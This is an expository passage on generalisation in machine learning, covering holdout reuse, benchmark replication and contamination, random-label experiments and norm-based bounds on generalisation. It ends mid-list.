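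An honest analyst can have the same problem. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. Their analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set into a simple classifier. The classifier's accuracy was above 63 per cent on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. The analyst had used the held-out data both to select the attributes and to score the classifier. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have solved this, because it would also have used the same data for both steps.

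### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the held-out set. For each model, it works as follows:

1. Compare the model's average loss on the training set with its average loss on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, return the training average. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
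3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose models do not overfit therefore learns very little about the held-out data. The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any single held-out example barely changes the probability of any answer, so the answers help little in fitting a model to particular examples. The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, with its reports off by up to the threshold of 0.04. When the researchers made 20 attributes truly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The researchers used less cautious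 settings than the proof requires.

Thresholdout in this form works poorly for interpolating networks. If a network has no training error and a test error of 5 per cent, the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.01, so almost every question uses up some of the budget. But Dwork and colleagues remark that any other estimate can replace the training error as the first guess, so an analyst could use the error on a separate validation set.

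Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for competitions, where the leaderboard only has to show the best score so far. It publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, only if a submission beats the previous best by a margin η. If η is 0.01 and the best error is 0.20, a submission with error 0.195 leaves the leaderboard unchanged, while one with error 0.187 moves it to 0.19. Since the score can improve only about 1/η times, the competition has a limited number of possible histories, and a union bound can cover every model that might arise in any of them. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participants adapt.

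This guarantee is narrower than estimating the true risk of every submission. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can do that for many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The best scores published by the Ladder also still reveal some information about the held-out data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits these scores, and proposes replacing each one with an estimate computed from random resamples of the held-out data.

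Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition, on predicting the quality of photographs, with the Ladder in place of the usual leaderboard. Participants had hardly overfitted to the original leaderboard, and the 1,785 submissions ended up in nearly the same order, with no statistically significant differences.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing models by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. To find out how much of the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and two of the authors labelled them. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to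 Flickr around the same time as the originals, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to check the labels. They then ran existing models on both the old and the new images. The old ImageNet images were the official validation set, which most papers treat as the test set.

| Dataset | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
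| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. Write T and T′ for its error on the old and new test sets, and R and R′ for its true risk under the old and new distributions. Then

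T′ − T = (R − T) + (R′ − R) + (T′ − R′).

The term T′ − R′ is the sampling error of the new test set. With 10,000 images, an exact binomial calculation limits it to about 1 point in either direction, so luck cannot explain a fall of 11. The term R − T is the effect of reusing the old test set. If it were the main cause, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning. They actually lost the least. In percentages, the new accuracy was roughly

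1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 on CIFAR-10, and 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 on ImageNet,

so every point gained on the old images was worth more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the fall came from R′ − R, a difference between the distributions. They acknowledged one gap in this argument. If reuse had cost every model about the same number of points, the slopes would not show it.

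The distribution was very sensitive to how the researchers selected images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, all with correctly labelled images. They chose the images by *selection frequency*, the fraction of workers who agreed that an image showed the object in its label. In the version that most closely matched the original test set, the average selection frequency was 0.73 and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. At an average of 0.85 it was 3.2 points lower, and at 0.93 it was 2.1 points higher.

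Matching the selection frequencies should have made the new images about as easy as the old ones, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that errors in the estimated frequencies had left the new images harder. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from only about ten workers, and the Flickr pool contained many poor images, some of which scored well by luck. The paper compares these images to fair coins that show only heads in ten tosses and are mistaken for coins that always land heads. Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point fall unexplained. The effect of reuse on ImageNet scores was therefore probably a few points at most.

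### Reuse in Kaggle competitions

Data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allow a cleaner test. Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. The two parts have the same distribution, so public scores that are consistently better than private ones suggest overfitting from repeated use of the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

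The researchers found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points of zero, and the differences were positive about as often as negative. The two scores agreed closely even in the competition with the most submissions, over 35,000. Among the top tenth of submissions, the researchers saw signs of mild overfitting, but the effect was typically below 1 point.

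Five competitions had larger gaps, and all had unusual data. One did not split its data randomly, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots public and private scores over time and shows that large gaps still occur in some competitions.

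Blum and Hardt suggest that so much reuse did so little harm because researchers who only care whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Another explanation is that the models are alike. The union bound adds up the chances of a misleading score as though the models' failures never overlapped, but if two models make nearly the same mistakes, their scores will usually both be too high or both be too low. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) showed that image classifiers are very similar, and that this allows a test set to be reliably reused more times. Neither effect protects against somebody who deliberately exploits the scores.

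### Test sets for language models

Language models add a more direct problem, called *benchmark contamination*. They learn from huge collections of web text, which may include published benchmark questions and answers. If so, the model is not independent of the test set even the first time the test is used. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 per cent. Adding more questions, with the same share memorised, makes the score more precise but does not remove the 8 extra points.

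Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination but not adaptive reuse. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. A test of 100 tasks estimates one model's error only to within 14 points, and the errors of 10,000 models chosen beforehand only to within 25 points. Even the 25-point guarantee no longer holds if participants adapt to their scores.

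A secret test can also have wrong answers in its key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 questions correctly would have scored about 84 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it bounds the model's rate of disagreement with the answer key rather than its actual error rate.

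Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked at what an average score leaves out even when the answers are right. They wrote 544 new questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and grouped them into families of four close variants. They published only about a fifth of the questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

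Two models can have the same true risk but differ in how consistently they answer the same question correctly. Suppose each is right 97 per cent of the time. The first always answers the same 97 questions out of 100 correctly and always fails the other three. The second has a 97 per cent chance of answering any question correctly at each attempt. Over four attempts, the first model gets 97 per cent of the questions right every time, but the second does so for only 0.97⁴, or 88.5 per cent. Both have a true risk of 0.03, because true risk is an average over questions and attempts. The difference in consistency matters to someone who needs the same task done correctly every day.

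A model's consistency is not a reliable measure of its accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on graduate economics problems in five rounds. Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems lowered accuracy from 55 to 44 per cent, but the models changed their answers between rounds about as often as before.

All these scores depend on how the testers chose the questions. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Their percentages therefore describe performance on questions selected for difficulty, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate in everyday use.

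### Why a good score is not an explanation

A held-out test set gives a high-probability bound on a model's average error on the distribution the test examples came from. If a network misclassifies 5 per cent of 10,000 fresh images, its true risk under that distribution is very probably below 6.4 per cent. The calculation would be the same for a softness threshold or the memorising rule. It does not use the model's size, its training or its fit to the training data, so it does not explain why this network predicts well when another that fits the same data might not.

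The test error does not show how much better the network could have been, either. In the terms of Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition, it estimates R(a), the true risk of the model that training returned, but not R(g), the lowest true risk in the class. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, ask when data can show that R(g) is above zero, in other words that even the best model in the class makes mistakes. If no model in the class fits the sample perfectly, the lowest training error provides such evidence. For a very flexible class, there may be none to find. Suppose the class can interpolate N examples and the analyst has n. Any method that wrongly reports a positive R(g) with probability at most α, whatever the distribution, can report one with probability at most

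α + n²/(2N),

even when R(g) really is positive. With 10,000 examples, a class that can interpolate ten billion, and α = 0.05, this is 0.055. An analyst could do almost as well by ignoring the data and reporting a positive value at random 5 per cent of the time. Someone dissatisfied with the network's 5 per cent error therefore cannot tell from those examples alone whether to search for a better setting of the weights or to change the model class.

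## What did training networks on random labels show?

A network might have low test error because its capacity is low in practice. Even a network with more than a million weights might behave like a member of a limited class of functions if training never reached the more complex functions its weights can express. Experiments in the mid-2010s gave strong evidence against this explanation.

### Growing a network past a perfect fit

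According to the textbook U-curve, once a network fits its training data perfectly, making it larger should only increase its test error. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, tested this on networks with one hidden layer. They shrank the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 100 pixels and trained wider and wider networks by SGD, without regularisation. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error. The test error kept falling as they added units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

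Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether test error kept falling with width because wider networks could represent better functions, which would reduce the approximation error and be consistent with the U-curve. They trained a very small network (4 units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and changed every label that disagreed with its predictions. Any network at least that wide could then represent the labels perfectly, so the approximation error was zero. With 2,000 training images, the test error still fell with width after the training error had reached zero. It fell even when they changed 5 per cent of the labels at random, although the wider networks could memorise this noise. They suggested that training itself favours solutions of low complexity, perhaps those with small weights.

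### Replacing the labels

The puzzle was therefore not new, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made it much sharper in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, then on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They kept the step size and other training settings the same. On this copy, the images no longer help to predict the labels, so every model has a true risk of 90 per cent.

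The networks included small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two *convolutional* designs, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The others had one or three fully connected middle layers of 512 units each. The table shows the results without weight decay or data augmentation, two regularisers discussed below.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy (%) | True labels: test accuracy (%) | Random labels: training accuracy (%) | Random labels: test accuracy (%) |
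|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100 | 82.00 | 100 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

(Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network over each small batch of examples.)

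All five networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. The loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and total training time rose only by a small constant factor. Since training was still easy, Zhang and colleagues concluded that these networks must generalise for a different reason than the one that makes them easy to train.

The network's 1.65 million 32-bit weights can hold about 53 million bits, far more than the roughly 166,000 needed to record 50,000 labels from ten classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one middle layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d features each. For their CIFAR-10 images, which they had cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, that is 102,352 weights.

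The proof first projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide. It then places one unit's threshold just before each example, so that each unit affects only the examples beyond its threshold. Suppose three examples land at 1, 2 and 3 and should have outputs 1, 0 and 1. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the network computes

w₁·max(t − 0.5, 0) + w₂·max(t − 1.5, 0) + w₃·max(t − 2.5, 0).

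Only the first unit is active at t = 1, so w₁ must be 2. The output at t = 2 then requires w₂ = −6, and the output at t = 3 requires w₃ = 10. The same procedure works for any number of examples. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary SGD finds weights that fit random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, then rearranged each image differently, and finally replaced the images with random noise. Inception still fitted the training data in each case. It started to fit the noise sooner than it fitted real photographs with random labels, possibly because photographs of the same kind of object resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels.

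In another experiment, they randomised each label with some probability between 0 and 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, but test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the noise increased. At intermediate levels, the networks learned the pattern that remained in the labels and also memorised the wrong labels.

### Turning regularisation on and off

In classical theory, the standard way to handle a rich model class is to penalise complexity. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested three common regularisers. *Weight decay* penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen outputs of a layer to zero during training. *Data augmentation* trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as random crops. The table shows the results for a larger network, Inception V3, on ImageNet.

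| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | on | on | on | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | on | off | off | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | off | off | on | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | off | off | off | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | off | on | on | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | off | off | on | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | off | off | off | 95.20 | 0.11 |

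The network fitted 95.20 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, although the researchers had not adjusted any settings for the task. They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. Without it, a network trained on the true labels still classified 59.80 per cent of new images correctly, when guessing would achieve 0.1 per cent. A network with dropout and weight decay, two forms of explicit regularisation, still memorised 91 per cent of the random labels.

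Whether regularisation is "not necessary" depends on what counts as good generalisation. On ImageNet, turning off all three regularisers raised the test error from 22 to 40 per cent, which would matter to anyone using the network. Data augmentation alone recovered 13 of the 18 lost points, but it does more than penalise complexity, because it adds the information that a cropped picture of a dog still shows a dog. On CIFAR-10, regularisation mattered less. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent, and turning off weight decay lowered the accuracy of the network with three layers of 512 units by only about a point.

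AlexNet was the one exception to the finding that regularised networks can still memorise random labels. With weight decay, it failed to converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels, so the penalty limited what training could fit. But this limit explains little of AlexNet's success on the true labels, where its test accuracy was 77.36 per cent with weight decay and 76.07 per cent without it.

### Why capacity cannot explain both results

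The argument against explanations based on capacity compares Inception's two unregularised runs on CIFAR-10:

1. Both runs used the same model class, training algorithm, number of examples and images. Only the labels differed.
2. The training error was zero in both runs. The test error was about 14 per cent with true labels and 90 per cent with random labels, so the generalisation gaps were about 0.14 and 0.90.
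3. Any bound on the gap that depends only on what the runs had in common must have the same value, B, for both.
4. The bound has to cover the run with random labels, so B must be at least about 0.90.
5. For the run with true labels, the bound therefore guarantees nothing better than an error rate of about 90 per cent, which is what guessing achieves.

An explanation that considers only the class and the algorithm therefore cannot account for both gaps. Bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail for this reason. Rademacher complexity itself measures how well a class can fit random labels, which is almost the same test.

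*Uniform stability* doesn't give a useful bound either, although it is a property of the algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one example in any training sample never changes the loss on any example by more than β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β. But the definition covers every possible sample, including those with random labels, so β cannot be much below 0.90 for this network.

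Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the classical account still fails if capacity counts only the functions that training can reach. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of this set the *effective capacity*. If the effective capacity were low, uniform convergence would hold for the reachable functions, and their training error would be close to their true risk. With random labels the true risk is 90 per cent, so the training error would also have been close to 90 per cent. It was zero, which means that the reachable functions include ones that fit random labels.

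Training on *true* labels may reach only a small, well-behaved part of this set. But which part it reaches would then depend on the labels, so the class and the algorithm would no longer be the whole explanation.

### The same behaviour without a neural network

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) replied that none of this is special to neural networks. They repeated the experiment with a *Gaussian process*, an older method that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the training data. In the version they used, similar inputs are likely to have similar outputs, so smooth functions have a high probability. But the method doesn't rule out any set of labels, so it can also fit noise.

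With random CIFAR-10 labels, the Gaussian process reached 100 per cent training accuracy and 10.4 per cent test accuracy. With true labels, it reached 72.8 and 54.3 per cent. Wilson's later paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this an exact reproduction, but the neural networks had fitted the true labels perfectly and this Gaussian process did not.

Zhang and colleagues had already fitted a closely related model, which also compares images by their pixels, exactly to the true labels. Without regularisation, its test error was 46 per cent, slightly lower than that of their fully connected networks. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports a test error of 22.57 per cent for a Gaussian process based on convolutional networks, which also fitted the training data perfectly. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization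 and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) found that even weakly regularised logistic regression, a simple linear method, memorised random labels but generalised well when the labels were informative.

So the reply is right that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks, but this means explanations based on capacity also fail for older, simpler methods.

Wilson and Izmailov instead distinguish between which functions a model *can* represent and how *likely* each one is under the model. Suppose the newcomer has ten pairs of nearly identical papayas and believes that the two papayas in a pair have a 90 per cent chance of tasting the same. For each pair, the labellings "both tasty" and "neither tasty" then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mixed labellings have probability 0.05 each. Any set of labels is possible under these beliefs, but one in which all ten pairs match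 is 9⁵, or 59,049, times as likely as one in which only five match.

A model's *marginal likelihood* is the probability it assigns to the training labels before it is fitted to them. Wilson and Izmailov estimated it for a Gaussian process on two CIFAR-10 classes and for a neural network on all ten. Both estimates fell as they randomised more labels. The later paper argues more broadly that long-established bounds weighted by a prior can explain why large networks generalise.

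### Explanations that depend on the data

Zhang and colleagues presented their experiment as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot explain why the network generalises only when trained on true labels. Marginal likelihood passes this test, but passing does not make a measure a good explanation. Training time also passes, since networks take longer to fit random labels, but training time alone does not explain why a network predicts well on new images.

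The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained model. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention Mikhail Belkin's caveat that bounds based on the margin, for example, might still apply. In a simple model, Smith and Le's weakly regularised logistic regression, the average margin was roughly 50 per cent larger with informative labels than with random ones. This result does not establish whether such differences lead to useful bounds for large networks.

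Replacing the labels leaves the images unchanged, so the images may still affect what a network learns. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that researchers trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped with the later task, so the networks had learned something about the images even though the labels contained no information. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised to the random labels.

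## Can a bound over a whole class of networks explain their success?

A bound can differ between true and random labels if it depends on the weights that training found. After the random-label experiments, researchers looked for bounds of this kind. These bounds still relied on uniform convergence, but their values varied from network to network, much as the penalty in structural risk minimisation varies from class to class.

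### Weight norms and margins

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) combines a network's confidence with its sensitivity to changes in the input. A classification network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its *margin* on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If a picture of a cat scores 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 3.

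The *spectral norm* of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a difference between two inputs. The function max(t, 0) never increases a difference, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much a change in the image can change the scores. If this limit is low and the margin is large, only a big change to the image can alter the prediction.

For a network with L layers, let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i, and let bᵢ measure how far the layer's weights are from a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero. The network's *spectral complexity* is

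C = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Suppose no input is longer than B. With high probability, every network and every γ > 0 then satisfy, up to constants, logarithms and a small allowance for bad luck,

R(h) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + B·C/(γ√n).

The number of weights does not appear in this bound. The ratio C/γ matters because rescaling the weights can change the margins without changing any predictions. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes every margin ten times as large, but it also multiplies C by 10 if the reference matrices are zero, so the ratio stays the same.

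The bound looked promising because it distinguished true labels from random ones, a test that capacity measures had failed. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins were also larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, which is harder. The result for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was less encouraging. Its normalised margins looked about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can learn something from CIFAR-100 and nothing from random labels.

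*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derived a similar bound from the effect of small changes in the weights. The bound contains the same product of spectral norms, which can grow exponentially with depth. If each of five layers can stretch a difference threefold, the product is 243.

### Bounds that grow with the data

These bounds should shrink as the training sample grows, because they have √n in the denominator. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this on MNIST. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, by SGD with a batch size of 1, and stopped each run when 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

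As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). But the product of the spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to n, and both bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many images would reduce the test error to about 37 per cent of its earlier value and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

Two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples also ended up further apart as the sample size n grew, so choosing a better reference point would not have solved the problem. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth depends on how one trains. Even so, a crude VC bound based on the number of weights at least falls as 1/√n, whereas the newer bounds replace that number with norms that grow with n.

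### The effect of noisy labels

A simpler difficulty is that, when labels are noisy, no bound on the generalisation gap that covers an interpolating model can tend to zero as the sample grows. Suppose each label is wrong with probability q, whatever the input, so that even the Bayes-optimal predictor has a true risk of q. An interpolating model has no training error, so its gap is at least q (0.10 on the papaya island) at every sample size.

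To show that an interpolating model is nearly optimal, a bound would have to converge to q, so constant factors, which theorists usually ignore, become decisive. A bound of 2q would guarantee only an error rate of at most 20 per cent on the island, where 10 per cent is achievable. Belkin, Ma and Mandal studied this problem in 2018 for kernel methods, which predict from similarities between examples. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the 2018 study found that label noise makes the norms in the bounds for these methods grow with the sample size.

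*Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) calculates the error that results from memorising noise under squared loss. If the noise in each label has variance σ² and the training inputs occur again with fresh noise, an interpolating model's expected squared error is 2σ², half from the memorised noise and half from the fresh noise. Every interpolating model has this same error on the training inputs, yet some do much better than others on unseen inputs.

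### A good classifier that fails on a typical sample

Nagarajan and Kolter also asked whether a tighter bound could succeed where the norm bounds had failed. The tightest uniform convergence bound covers only the models that the training algorithm would return on typical samples. They constructed a problem without label noise in which even this bound is nearly vacuous.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number, D, of noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

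A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and adds y times the input for each training example. It ends up with weights 2n·u on the signal and v = y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ on the noise. Its prediction is correct if its output multiplied by the true label is positive. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000, this product works out as follows:

- **On a new example**, the signal contributes 2n · 2 · (1/n) = 4. The new noise is almost perpendicular to v and typically adds or subtracts about 1. The classifier errs about 3 times in 100,000.
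- **On a training example**, the signal again contributes 4. But z is now one of the vectors that make up v, so the noise contributes its squared length, about 32. The total is about 36.
- **On a training example with its noise reversed**, from z to −z, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes −32. The total is about −28, so the prediction is wrong.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every example in the training sample S therefore gives a sample S′ that the classifier gets entirely wrong. Yet S′ is just as typical as S, because z and −z are equally likely.

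A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction δ of possible samples, but these must be the same samples for every classifier. The chance that S or S′ is among them is at most 2δ, so for most samples S the bound must hold on both. It must therefore hold for the classifier trained on S when evaluated on S′. This classifier's true risk is close to 0 and its empirical risk on S′ is 1, so any bound on the absolute difference is close to 1.

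*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out that this does not contradict the fundamental theorem, which does not concern one algorithm's success on one distribution. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a low test error and a useful bound, but in this example no argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

The same thing happened in a neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. As the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the network's test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although the new set was as typical a sample as the original.

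Two-dimensional slices of the input space showed the cause. Near random new points, the network's decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres, as it should, but near training points it bulged far enough to put both spheres on the same side. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities around the training data. They measured the failure in this network but did not prove it. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that the results leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

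### One-sided bounds

The argument depends on bounding the difference between true and empirical risk in both directions. Someone who relies on a low training error only needs to know that R(h) − Rₙ(h) is not large. On S′ this difference is about −1, which is harmless because the classifier's true risk is far below its error on S′. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but noted that existing techniques control both directions. They also showed that their result covers PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state as one-sided.

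*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) notes that no such impossibility result can hold for one-sided bounds. Every classifier in the pruned class has true risk at most some small ε, so R(h) − Rₙ(h) cannot exceed ε on any sample. But this explains little, because it assumes that the class contains only good classifiers. A more useful bound would cover a class that the analyst can describe without knowing the true risks, such as all weight vectors up to a certain length.

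Ebtekar and colleagues proved that one-sided bounds over such a class can fail too. Their example is a linear regression with a few signal features and very many junk features unrelated to the label. The shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly absorbs the noise by putting tiny weights on the junk features, and its true risk approaches the best possible. But the largest one-sided gap among all weight vectors of at most this length grows without limit as the sample grows.

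### Counting only the models that interpolate

A further restriction makes the bound work in this example. UBC's *Does any of this stuff even work?* (2022), a University of British Columbia lecture, describes a 2021 result by Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro about weight vectors that fit the training data exactly. If the inputs are Gaussian, then under suitable conditions every such vector of length at most B has an expected squared error of at most about

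B² · (average squared length of an input) / n.

Suppose n is 10,000 and the label noise has variance 1. The one signal feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and the junk features have a total variance of 100. The junk weights needed to absorb the noise have a squared length of about 10,000/100 = 100, so B² is about 101. The average squared length of an input is also 101, so the bound is about 101 · 101/10,000 = 1.02. Because of the label noise, no model can have an expected error below 1.

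This bound converges to the noise level, as a useful bound for an interpolating model must. It still covers a whole class of models, and the lecture argues that it counts as uniform convergence because theorists have analysed perfect fits this way since the 1980s. But the proof depends heavily on Gaussian inputs and linear models. UBC mentions that the approach also applies to random-feature networks, in which only the last layer learns. In 2021, Yang, Bai and Mei calculated the exact gap between uniform convergence and test error for these networks. Random-feature networks are still much simpler than a deep network in which every layer learns.

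### Testing the measures directly

A bound that is far too loose might still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. In *Fantastic generalization measures and where to find them* (2020), Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared over 40 measures with the networks' generalisation. Many measures based on weight norms did poorly, and some tended to rank the networks in the wrong order. Measures of how much the weights can change without harming the fit did better.

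Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for overparameterised models, no bound calculated only from the training sample and the trained model can be tight for every algorithm and every distribution. Much as in the no-free-lunch argument, the same sample and trained network can occur whether the network is right about all other images or coin tosses decided their labels. The bound would have the same value in both cases, so it could not be tight in both.

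They also showed that adding information about the algorithm does not fully solve this. If an algorithm learns certain distributions well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on all distributions. A bound could still be tight on photographs, for example, but it would have to depend on something that distinguishes photographs from arbitrary data.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtained a much tighter bound by not using the weights at all. They applied it to CIFAR-10 as follows:

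1. As in cross-validation, train a network on four fifths of the training images and hold out the rest.
2. Classify each held-out image by the labels of the training images closest to it in the network's last hidden layer, and count the mistakes.
3. Count how often these nearest-neighbour predictions differ from the network's own.
4. Count how often this network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, using fresh images without labels.

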